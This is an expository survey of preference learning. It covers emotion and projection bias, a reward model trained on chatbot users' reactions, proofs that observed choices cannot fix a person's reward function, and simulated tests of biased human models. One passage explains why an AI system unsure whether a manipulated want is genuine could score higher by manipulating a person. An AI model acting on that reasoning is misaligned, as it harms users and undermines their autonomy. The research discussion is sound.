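Visceral factors offer an alternative to hyperbolic discounting as an explanation of impulsive choice. In a 1984 study, Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority preferred to avoid it, but most changed their minds after labour began. Christensen-Szalanski explained this by hyperbolic discounting. Loewenstein replies that hyperbolic discounting should have led some women to change their minds as labour approached, but none did so before it started. The pain seems to have mattered more than the shrinking delay. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds,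 so experience did little to prevent the reversal.

Discounting also has trouble explaining why people want a cookie when cookie shops vent the smell of baking into shopping malls, since the smell doesn't make a cookie available any sooner. Similarly, children in Walter Mischel's experiments found it harder to wait for a better treat when either treat was in front of them, but a photograph of the treats helped them wait. A designer who wants to predict impulsive purchases may therefore need to know what the person could see and smell as well as how long they had to wait.

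### The angry reply

Suppose sending a sharp reply is worth −2 to someone when they are calm and +2 when they are angry, and not sending it is worth 0. With β = 1, they send the reply 12% of the time when calm and 88% of the time when angry. If they are angry on a quarter of the occasions, they send it 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.88 ≈ 31% of the time. Fitting a one-state model to this rate gives sending a value of ln(0.31/0.69) ≈ −0.80.

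That estimate greatly understates how much the person wants to avoid sending the reply when calm, and it has the wrong sign when they are angry. It also differs from the average of the two values over time, which is −1.

The estimate also depends on when the system collects its data. If three quarters of the observations come from angry moments, perhaps because the person writes more email when upset, the sending rate rises to 69% and the inferred value becomes +0.80, even though what the person wants in each state hasn't changed. An email assistant that chose the higher-scoring option would go from never sending a sharp reply under the first estimate to always sending one under the second.

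Collecting more choices of the same kind cannot solve the problem, because a person with one stable value of −0.80 would also send 31% of the replies. The most direct solution is to record the person's emotional state at each choice, where the law allows emotion detection. Even a detector that identifies each state correctly only 80% of the time helps, giving inferred values of +0.22 for the moments it labels angry and −1.53 for those it labels calm. A designer who knows the detector's error rate can then work back to +2 and −2.

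If moods last, the timing of sharp replies provides another clue. When the person answers two emails in the same mood, both replies are sharp about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for someone with a single stable value. With at least three replies from each spell of a mood, a designer can estimate how often the person sends sharp replies in each of the two states and how common each state is, assuming that the mood stays constant within a spell and the choices are otherwise independent. But sharp replies might also cluster because one colleague is especially rude. The designer still could not tell from this pattern which state is anger, or which state's wants the assistant should serve.

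### Predictions made in another state

A designer could instead ask people, while they are calm, what they would want when angry. The trouble is that people's current state affects their answers. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people correctly predict the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. If someone is now in state s′, their prediction of how much they will value c in state s is

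ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′).

At α = 0 the prediction is accurate, and at α = 1 the person expects to feel exactly as they do now.

The paper's clearest evidence comes from an experiment on hunger by Read and van Leeuwen (1998). The researchers asked office workers to choose a snack to receive in a week, either late in the afternoon, when the workers could expect to be hungry, or right after lunch. They also varied whether the workers were hungry when they chose. The options included apples, bananas, crisps and chocolate bars. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

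| State when choosing | Delivery when hungry | Delivery after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Just eaten | 56% | 26% |

Workers took their future hunger into account, but their current hunger also affected the choice. If we assume that the 78% and 26% show what people want in each state, fitting the Boltzmann model gives α ≈ 0.31 for hungry workers choosing for after lunch and α ≈ 0.44 for workers who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry afternoon. These estimates are rough because they compare different groups of people. Still, office workers are often hungry in the afternoon, and that experience did not remove the bias.

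People make a similar error about each other. In a study of coffee mugs that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, owners asked an average of $6.37 for their mug, while people without one offered $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, although the researchers rewarded accurate guesses. Each group's guess was only a little more than halfway from its own price to the other group's.

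With α = 0.4, the calm email writer would predict that sending a sharp reply when angry will be worth +0.4, but the true value is +2. The angry writer would predict −0.4 for tomorrow morning instead of −2. A designer relying on these answers would conclude that anger makes little difference to this person. It is uncertain whether α is this large for anger. Loewenstein and colleagues list further studies consistent with projection bias for sexual arousal, pain, thirst, fear and heroin craving, but none for anger.

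People can also mispredict the feelings on which they base their choices. In one study that the same paper cites, people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would score 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Someone who pays a lot to avoid a feeling may be overestimating how bad it will be, and a preference learner that treats the payment as an accurate measure will copy the mistake.

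### Inferring emotions from goals and events

The models so far predict choices from feelings, but psychologists have also modelled how observers predict feelings from choices and events. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) used a television game in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

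Their model first applies the Boltzmann rule in reverse to infer from a player's choice how much the player cares about money, fairness and reputation, and what they expected the other player to do. It then compares the outcome with those preferences and expectations, and calculates what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it uses these comparisons to predict the strength of 20 emotions, through a mapping that the researchers fitted to the judgments of 554 observers. For a player who leaves with nothing, the model predicts more envy if the player chose to split and more regret if they chose to steal.

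The researchers tested the model against predictions by 1,512 other observers, who saw a photo and a brief description of each of 20 invented players. Agreement was 0.854, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.762 without the step that infers the player's wants from their choice, and to 0.663 when the model accounted only for money.

The model was much worse at predicting how observers would adjust their judgments for a particular player, such as a software engineer or a city councilman. Agreement on these differences was 0.439, though it was only 0.089 and 0.116 for the two reduced models. A personal assistant would depend on this ability because it deals with one individual.

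These scores measure agreement with observers, who may be wrong about what the players feel. Houlihan and colleagues deliberately did not test whether the observers were right, but they cite earlier work that used people's own reports. In that work, a classifier received human ratings of 25 aspects of each event, such as whether the person could control it. It picked the emotion that people reported, from 14 options, for 51% of 6,000 real-life events. That is far better than chance, but it would be an unreliable way to decide whether someone really wanted to send an email.

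### Emotion as evidence of what someone wants

*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) reviews models that include reasoning from a person's emotions back to their other mental states. A smile suggests that someone wanted an outcome, and wide eyes suggest that they did not expect it. Bayes' rule can combine evidence from these reactions with evidence from choices. Suppose people look dismayed after 60% of unwanted outcomes and 10% of wanted ones. If a system starts with even odds, one dismayed look raises the probability that the person did not want the outcome to 86%.

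Regret is an especially tempting signal because it can reveal a gap between what people expected from a choice and what they got. A designer could treat a regretted choice as an error and give it less weight when inferring what the person wants. This might help with the angry email if the sender regrets it whenever they calm down.

But people also regret good decisions that turn out badly. An uninsured traveller feels strong regret on one trip in 20, while an insured traveller feels mild regret on the other 19. Insurance looks like the mistake if we only count regrets, but going uninsured looks worse once we add up their strength, since the average regret per trip is 0.81 without insurance and 0.19 with it. The absence of regret doesn't show that a choice was right either. If Bob takes the agency's job and never hears about the better one, he has no particular reason to regret it.

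Another proposal is to measure separately how much a person likes something, how much they want it (how driven they are to seek it), and whether they approve of it. A system could estimate liking from facial expressions, wanting from choices, and approval from what people say. A dieter may like and want a donut without approving of it, while an addict may crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Separate measurements reveal these conflicts, which a single score would hide. The designer still has to decide how to combine the measurements before the system can act. The system may choose the donut if all three count equally, but not if disapproval acts as a veto.

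*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children's choices can conflict with what they want. The children choose between a tray with two treats and a tray with five, knowing that they will receive the treats from the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway and get only two. A learner that assumed the children chose the outcome they wanted would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

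Sotala instead looks for values in affect, the positive or negative feeling that people attach to ideas. In reinforcement learning, a reward is what an agent receives now, while the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. Sotala suggests that the brain stores such values partly as affect. This would explain why feelings spread from one thing to another. A person with a fear of snakes may start avoiding the zoo, and later any occasion where someone might invite them to the zoo, much as a learning program lowers the value of situations that tend to lead to a bad one. It would also explain why affect changes with the state of the body. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but they want and like them when they are short of salt.

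These examples also show why affect would be difficult to use as a training target. A system that treated every negative feeling as a value would help the person with the phobia avoid more and more of ordinary life. A system that measured affect while someone was angry would face the email problem again. Sotala acknowledges that wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and focuses on liking because it seems closer to what people care about. Sotala presents this as a preliminary conjecture. The philosophical view that emotions are judgments of value would support it further, but that view is also contested.

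### Complaints as training ratings

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, train a reward model on reactions that chatbot users express in ordinary conversation. They take conversations from WildChat, a large collection, and use a language model to sort the message a user sends after each answer into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They drop most of the neutral messages and number the other levels from 1 to 4, which leaves about 186,000 rated answers.

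The reward model learns the probability that an answer's rating will exceed each level, and its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If an answer has a 90% chance of a rating above 1, a 60% chance of a rating above 2 and a 10% chance of a rating above 3, its score is 2.6. This replaces the usual comparison of two answers with a prediction of how satisfied a user will seem.

Users gave few clear signals. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues therefore counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive, though a person may ask one because the first answer was confusing. They also relabelled some neutral messages as positive when the user had reacted well to a nearby answer on a similar topic. This added about 12,000 positive examples.

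The method nevertheless produced a useful reward model. On the hard section of RM-Bench, which tests whether superficial features such as style and length distort a reward model's scores, the larger version scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight conventional models. On another benchmark, RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, below the best score of 95.1%. Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores improved the chatbot's results on tests of writing and mathematics.

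The clearest confusion in the ratings involved refusals. Users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request, and the original labels treated these refusals as bad answers. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels, only 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the smaller model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. However, the corrections also lowered its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

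Mood could cause a similar confusion that is harder to correct. Suppose calm users complain about 10% of good answers and upset users complain about 40%. If half the people asking about tax penalties are upset, but only a tenth of those asking about recipes, equally good answers will draw complaints 25% of the time on tax and 13% on recipes. This matters little when a system compares two answers to the same question, since the same user's mood affects both. But Peng and colleagues present their scores' comparability across questions as an advantage, and in those comparisons the difference in mood would look like a difference in quality. The model's input also includes the earlier conversation, which may contain signs that a user is upset. Training would then teach the model to predict a lower rating, which is an accurate forecast of satisfaction but a poor measure of the answer's quality.

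Comparing answers to the same question does not help when a user's mood changes which answer they prefer. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a furious email may thank it warmly for the harshest draft. Under this scheme, that draft would earn the top rating and keep it even if the user regretted the email the next morning.

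## Proofs about what choices cannot reveal

A person's reward function is identifiable if unlimited, error-free observation of their behaviour would be enough to determine it. If it is not identifiable, some doubt about what the person wants will remain however much data a designer collects. Some of that doubt is harmless. For example, adding 5 to every dessert's reward changes neither the person's choices nor an assistant's. The doubt matters when two reward functions explain all of the behaviour equally well but would lead an assistant to act differently.

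This can happen even with perfect data. One set of proofs assumes the designer knows nothing about how wants produce choices, and another assumes the designer knows almost everything about it.

### Wants and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a "planner", any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. A pair fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, produces what the person does. The learner in the proofs already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

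Suppose someone always asks for fruit when ordering dinner at noon, and always asks for cake when ordering at the table. At least five pairs fit:

| Pair | What the person wants | How the person chooses | What an assistant would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Fruit when ordering at noon, cake when ordering at the table | Picks what they want | Whatever they order |
| Anti-rational | Cake when ordering at noon, fruit when ordering at the table | Picks what they don't want | The opposite of what they order |
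| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Says "fruit" at noon and "cake" at the table, whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Impulsive | Fruit | Picks what they want at noon, grabs cake at the table | Fruit |
| Self-denying | Cake | Picks what they don't want at noon, takes cake at the table | Cake |

The fully rational pair gives a reward of 1 to everything the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational pair changes the 1s to −1s and has a planner that minimizes reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner always leaves the behavior unchanged, and the same reversal turns the impulsive pair into the self-denying one. The self-denying pair describes some real people, who love cake and talk themselves out of it for no good reason.

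The general theorem is easy to prove, because any reward function fits the observed behaviour when combined with a planner that ignores rewards and repeats that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function fits the observed behaviour and makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

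When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach by measuring a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running a pair's planner on its reward function gives the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour alone need be only slightly longer than a program for the simplest pair. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into one for the fully rational, anti-rational or indifferent pair, so these three are always close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs also takes only a few lines, so the self-denying pair is about as simple as the impulsive one. The remedy still fails if we count the program's running time as well as its length.

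The proof depends on the choice of programming language. One could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the impulsive pair, which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as flipping a sign or finding a maximum are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

To conclude that simplicity picks the wrong pair, they also need the intended pair to be noticeably longer than its rivals. They argue for this but call it a conjecture. The intended pair has to include the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and explain why the shift is smaller for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a bias. People disagree about that across cultures, and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

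A reasonable objection to this step is that the intended pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if wants and a planner do in fact produce it. The other pairs would then be slightly longer, because their programs would have to contain the intended pair to generate the behaviour. Nobody knows whether human behaviour is like this.

Even if it is, the sign-reversed pair is nearly as simple. A common way to favour simple hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's starting weight for every extra bit in its program. If the self-denying pair were ten bits longer, the impulsive pair would start about 1,000 times as likely. But those ten bits would reflect the conventions of the programming language more than anything about the person, and no later observation could change the ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

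Practical systems don't search through every possible planner, so they rarely conclude that people want the opposite of what they choose. The Boltzmann model with a positive β excludes that possibility from the start. The result establishes that this exclusion comes from the designer rather than the data.

### Ambiguity when the human model is known

Skalse and Abate show that the reward function is still ambiguous even when the learner is given far more information. Their learner receives the person's discount function, the value of β, whether the person is naive or sophisticated about future changes of mind, and exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation.

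This is because Boltzmann choices depend only on differences in value between the actions available at the same moment. If every option at the gym door becomes worse by 40, the person chooses between them exactly as before. They would be less keen to reach the door, but an extra reward for buying the membership can cancel that out. Such changes are called potential shaping. The "potential" is the amount by which all the values in a situation shift together, and it can differ between situations.

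In the gym example from the same paper, the discount function is 1/(1+t), so a reward one step away counts for half. Adding 20 to the reward for buying and subtracting 40 from both actions inside the gym therefore leaves behaviour unchanged:

| | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
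| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |

With the shaped rewards, buying and then exercising is worth 19 − 56/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, the same as before. At the gym door, exercising is still worth 1 less than going home. So the two reward functions produce the same choices with the same probabilities, even though the second describes a very different person, who gets a thrill from signing up and hates being in a gym.

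Suppose an assistant regards this person's impatience as the problem, so it adds up their rewards without discounting. Joining and exercising totals 13 under the original rewards, so the assistant recommends it. With the shaped rewards, the total is −7, and the assistant recommends staying away.

Skalse and Abate prove, for sophisticated people (Theorem 6) and naive people (Theorem 7), that two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by the appropriate form of potential shaping. Unlimited data would therefore rule out every reward function except the true one and its shaped versions.

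Theorems 8 and 9 cover using the learned reward with a different discount function. Under Theorem 8, if the two discount functions differ at any delay that could matter, there is some environment in which the ambiguity in the reward changes the resulting behaviour. Theorem 9 applies to almost every environment, since the person's actions need only affect the chance of reaching some later situation. It requires the two discount functions to have different ratios d(1)/d(0), where d(0) is the weight of an immediate reward and d(1) the weight of a reward one step away. Then, for any true reward function, another one fits the person's behaviour equally well but gives different behaviour under the new discounting. The best course of action can even differ between the two reward functions.

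For the discount function 1/(1+t), the ratio is 1/2. Theorem 9 therefore applies to an assistant that discounts exponentially with factor γ unless γ is also 1/2. With that factor, joining and exercising is worth −1.5 under both sets of gym rewards. But if each step is a day, a reward a week away would count for less than 1% of its value, so the assistant would not be taking a patient view of the person's interests. Theorem 8 still applies, because the two discount functions differ at a delay of two steps, where 1/(1+t) gives a weight of 1/3 and the exponential gives 1/4.

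*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that rewards are also ambiguous for a person who discounts exponentially and chooses with random error. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 40 rewards to learn, but perfect knowledge of behaviour provides only 30 independent constraints on them. The remaining ambiguity does no harm if the assistant acts in the same environment with the same discount factor. For an impulsive person, though, the designer often wants to use a different discount function, and then the ambiguity matters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging a source of data by whether the ambiguity it leaves affects the intended use.

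### When the discounting is unknown too

In practice a designer would also have to learn how impatient the person is. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that procrastination, a natural source of evidence, reveals little about this. They consider someone who must decide each day whether to finish a task before a deadline, when the benefit of finishing varies randomly each day.

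Suppose finishing a tax form is worth 10 on 30% of days, 1 on another 30%, and less than 0 on the rest. On the last day, a patient person finishes it if it is worth 1 or 10, which happens 60% of the time. The day before, waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.3, so they finish it only if it is worth 10 that day. An impulsive person who halves the value of everything in the future puts waiting at 1.65 and makes the same choices, so a record of when people file would not distinguish the two.

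Heidhues and Strack prove a much more general version. If the chance of finishing, among those who haven't, never falls as the deadline approaches, then any degree of impatience can explain the record, given a suitable distribution of benefits and whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. The result assumes that the designer cannot observe the benefits and that they follow the same distribution every day. A designer who knew what the task was worth each day could learn more.

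### How far the proofs reach

Skalse and Abate's theorems guarantee that some misleading reward function fits, but a learner won't necessarily choose it. In the gym example, the assistant's advice changes only if the extra reward for signing up exceeds 13. A designer who knows roughly how much people enjoy signing up for gyms could rule out a reward that large.

The theorems also assume that every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. One reason is that hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so a reward of 1 at every step forever would have infinite value. The assumption covers a single gym visit but not a dessert habit with no fixed end, or a game that continues until a coin lands heads, even though that game is certain to end.

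Despite these limits, designers can reduce the ambiguity, but they probably can't eliminate it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone can realistically eliminate it outside very narrow domains.

### Watching people in several environments

Changing the environment can separate reward functions that look identical in the original one. Suppose the gym introduces a waiting period that delays a new member's first visit by one step. Buying and then exercising is now worth 1.2 with the original rewards and 7.8 with the shaped ones. With β = 1, a naive person would sign up 76% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second.

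General results of this kind exist for less impulsive people. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the person chooses optimally, an experimenter who can design environments freely needs only a few of them to remove this kind of ambiguity. Cao and colleagues allow for random error and prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount rates in the same environment, can determine the reward function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which this is possible. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that sufficiently varied environments can make a learned reward transfer to new ones even without complete identification.

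Cao and colleagues assume that the designer knows the discount rates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests what happens when the designer does not know them. In a toy problem with two demonstrators who shared a reward function, for every pair of discount factors on a fine grid, some reward function reproduced both demonstrators' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions transferred badly to new tasks.

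Observing a person in more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the anti-rational pair still fits that behavior. Combining environments also requires the designer to assume that the person wants the same things in all of them. If someone writes one email calmly and another in anger, this means assuming that anger doesn't create wants of its own.

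### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which no observation of behaviour could supply. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions.

In the dessert example, Russell's idea that people generally make the obvious choice removes the anti-rational and indifferent pairs. To remove the fully rational pair, the designer could assume that a dessert is worth the same to the person whenever they order it. The designer would then be deciding that a wish for cake that appears only at the table isn't a separate want that deserves to be met.

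The impulsive and self-denying pairs remain. Each treats one of the two orders as a mistake, so choosing between them requires a rule about which order to trust. A designer might trust choices made away from temptation. That rule gives the answer most people would expect for cake, but it could be badly wrong for someone with anorexia, whose plans at noon may be the unhealthy ones.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests letting the person make this judgment instead, so that something counts as a bias only if the person would call it one. Someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy would take a different slice if the largest were gone. This is an error under the rule that unchosen options shouldn't affect a choice, but the person would probably defend it as good manners, in which case the proposal would not count it as a bias. The proposal's weakness is that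 a system can influence what people endorse by how it asks. The essay therefore suggests relying on what the person endorsed during a period the system could not have affected, such as the previous year.

Leaving the question open can be dangerous when a system has this sort of influence. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert may now want it, or the advert may have overridden what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both accounts fit the same behaviour, and that a system unsure between them may have a reason to manipulate. Suppose the system scores 4 for serving someone's existing wants. If it instead creates a new want that is very easy to satisfy, it scores 100 if that want is genuine and 0 if it isn't. Even if the system thinks there is only a 5% chance that the new want is genuine, manipulation has an expected score of 5, which is higher than 4.

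### Wishes, commitments and regret

The same problem arises when a designer asks people what they want, because speaking is also behaviour, and a planner can produce words just as it produces orders for cake. If someone says they want fruit, the designer has to assume that they are sincere and know their own mind. With that assumption, the designer can use a clear statement to choose between the impulsive and self-denying pairs, but this gives what people say priority over what they do.

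Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has an excellent poker hand and matches a bet from Bob, who has been betting very confidently. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. The two motives have exactly opposite reward functions, but both lead her to match the bet. We could distinguish them if we knew whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner. If Alice were a computer program, we could check the code, provided that the names in it mean what they appear to mean, but for a person we would need to know which brain processes represent which thoughts.

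Offering a contract that forces the person to exercise would distinguish the sophisticated hyperbolic discounter from the exponential discounter who behaves identically at the gym. But if the person signs the contract when buying the membership, that choice gives no information about the thrill of signing up for the gym, because the contract is worth 1 with both the original and the shaped rewards.

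A contract signed one step earlier, to buy the membership at the next step and then exercise, is worth −1/2 − 16/3 + 30/4 ≈ 1.7 with the original rewards and 19/2 − 56/3 + 30/4 ≈ −1.7 with the shaped ones, so only the person with the original rewards tends to accept it. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that when one plan has the highest undiscounted total, a hyperbolic discounter who chooses far enough ahead will prefer it. Advance commitments can therefore resolve the ambiguity that matters for an assistant that doesn't discount. But to use them this way, the designer has to put what a person plans far ahead above what they want when the time comes. The method also doesn't work for naive people, who see no need for a contract.

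Regret could provide the same information, if people weigh past rewards equally when they look back. Under both sets of rewards, someone who bought a membership and went home will wish they had exercised, because exercising would have been better by 14, so this regret doesn't distinguish the two sets. The designer needs to ask whether they would rather have joined and exercised or never have joined at all. Never joining totals 0 either way, while joining and exercising totals 13 with the original rewards and −7 with the shaped ones. Relying on the answer means trusting hindsight over the person's view at the time, and someone who has forgotten how miserable a workout felt may answer wrongly.

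## Tests of simple against detailed human models

The designer of a preference-learning system has to assume something about how people make mistakes, but can choose how detailed that assumption is. A simple human model gets some people wrong, while a detailed one needs more data and computing and may still describe the wrong mistakes. To measure these drawbacks, researchers need to know what a person really wants. They rarely do, so most tests use simulated people. The researcher picks a reward function, programs an agent to pursue it with some bias, and checks how well a learning system recovers the reward function from the agent's behaviour.

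### Biases planted in simulated people

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) programmed eight kinds of irrational agent. A rational agent values a situation by adding the reward from its best action to the value of wherever that action leads. Each kind of irrational agent has a bias that changes one part of this calculation. For example, a myopic agent looks only a few steps ahead, while an optimistic one overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The agents acted in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. A learner watched up to 30 of an agent's actions and updated its beliefs about the reward function by Bayes' rule.

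A learner that assumed the Boltzmann model did very badly with biased agents. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. For example, on a grid, an agent that looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because it never notices a larger one further away. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the agent compared the two, so it concludes that the small reward is nearly as good.

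The learner didn't need an exact model to avoid such mistakes. When it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it still did much better in many cases than with the Boltzmann model. It even did better when it assumed the wrong form of myopia. This suggests knowing that a diner is impulsive may matter more than knowing whether their k is 0.8 or 1.2.

Chan and colleagues found that seven of the eight departures from rationality, at some strength, made behaviour more informative, provided the learner modelled them correctly. They had expected rational agents to be the easiest to learn from. The dessert example shows how this can happen. Suppose fruit is worth 1 at the table and another 3.5 the next day, and we want to know whether cake is worth 1.5 or 3. A patient diner who makes no mistakes values fruit at 4.5 and takes it either way, so we learn nothing. An impulsive diner with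 k = 1 values fruit at 2.75, so they take fruit if cake is worth 1.5 and cake if it is worth 3, and we learn which from one dinner. But if they took the cake, a learner that mistook them for a patient diner would conclude that it is worth more than 4.5.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the learner's confidence in the true one stayed at about 25%, where it started. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and with this driver the learner's confidence typically rose to about 50%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage requires a precise model of the bias. They suggest that people could act myopically on purpose when teaching robots, but they did not test this with real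 people.

### Learning the bias from behaviour

A system may be able to learn a bias that its designer doesn't know. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting what the agent would do from a map and a set of rewards. They gave it 8,000 demonstrations by simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids. In one version, the network learned the bias from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. In another, it was given none of the rewards but started out imitating a rational agent.

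Each method's score was the share of the available true reward earned by planning with the rewards it inferred. Averaged over twelve kinds of agent, the network scored 89.5% with known rewards and 86.4% without. The same network trained to assume a Boltzmann agent scored 79.7%. The gain over this Boltzmann version was especially large for naive hyperbolic discounters who also made random slips, where the scores were 98.5% and 77.3%.

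A neural network plans only approximately. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planning program scored 98.1% and the network 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results support that conclusion mainly for agents that make no random slips. When an otherwise rational agent made random slips, the exact program scored 8.7% and the network 91.4%.

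The study also measured how well each method predicted the agent's actions after the walls on the map had changed. For the rational agent, the best predictor was the worst at finding the rewards:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Available reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning program | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network trained with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Network with no known rewards and no rational starting point | 72.4% | 2.6% |

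Many squares have several equally good moves, which is partly why the exact program could predict poorly and still find the rewards. The last network could fit the behaviour with any combination of rewards and planner, and it learned one that predicted well with almost useless rewards. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, so a designer can't choose a human model by predictive accuracy alone.

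### How much a small error matters

No human model will be exact, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. They measured this error as the model's divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the probabilities get less accurate.

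In the worst case, a tiny error in the human model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Hong and colleagues show this for actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, by constructing a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

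They also prove a more reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Here c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. Halving the average divergence halves this limit on the error. The proof requires the curve to bend the same way everywhere. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely. Many natural biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

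The researchers then tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the human model, the inferred position became more accurate.

This is good evidence that improving a human model helps, but the theorem still allows a large mistake about the cake eater's reward, because the model's error is large. If fruit's reward is 1.5 higher than cake's and β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts cake on 18% of evenings, but the person takes it on 70%. Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the divergence that myopia can cause, but it is loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the bound is 40, while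 a model that gave all four actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.4.

A designer can also be wrong about which options the person had, which is the subject of *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). For example, if the kitchen has run out of fruit, ordering cake is not evidence that the person prefers cake to fruit.

### Choosing β with care

A designer who keeps the Boltzmann model can at least fit β to the person. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by giving people four practice reward functions, with five questions or tasks for each, and measuring how reliably they pursued them. They then used the fitted β to infer an unknown reward.

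In simulations, fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations by myopic agents and by agents who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimistic agents. Even with β fitted, the Boltzmann model often did much worse than a correct model of the bias.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone prefers fruit to cake by 1 unit of reward but takes cake once by mistake. Under the true reward function, the probability of this slip is 27% at β = 1, 5% at β = 3 and less than 0.01% at β = 10. A learner that assumes a high β therefore almost rules out the true reward function after one slip, while one that assumes a low β stays uncertain for longer but can recover.

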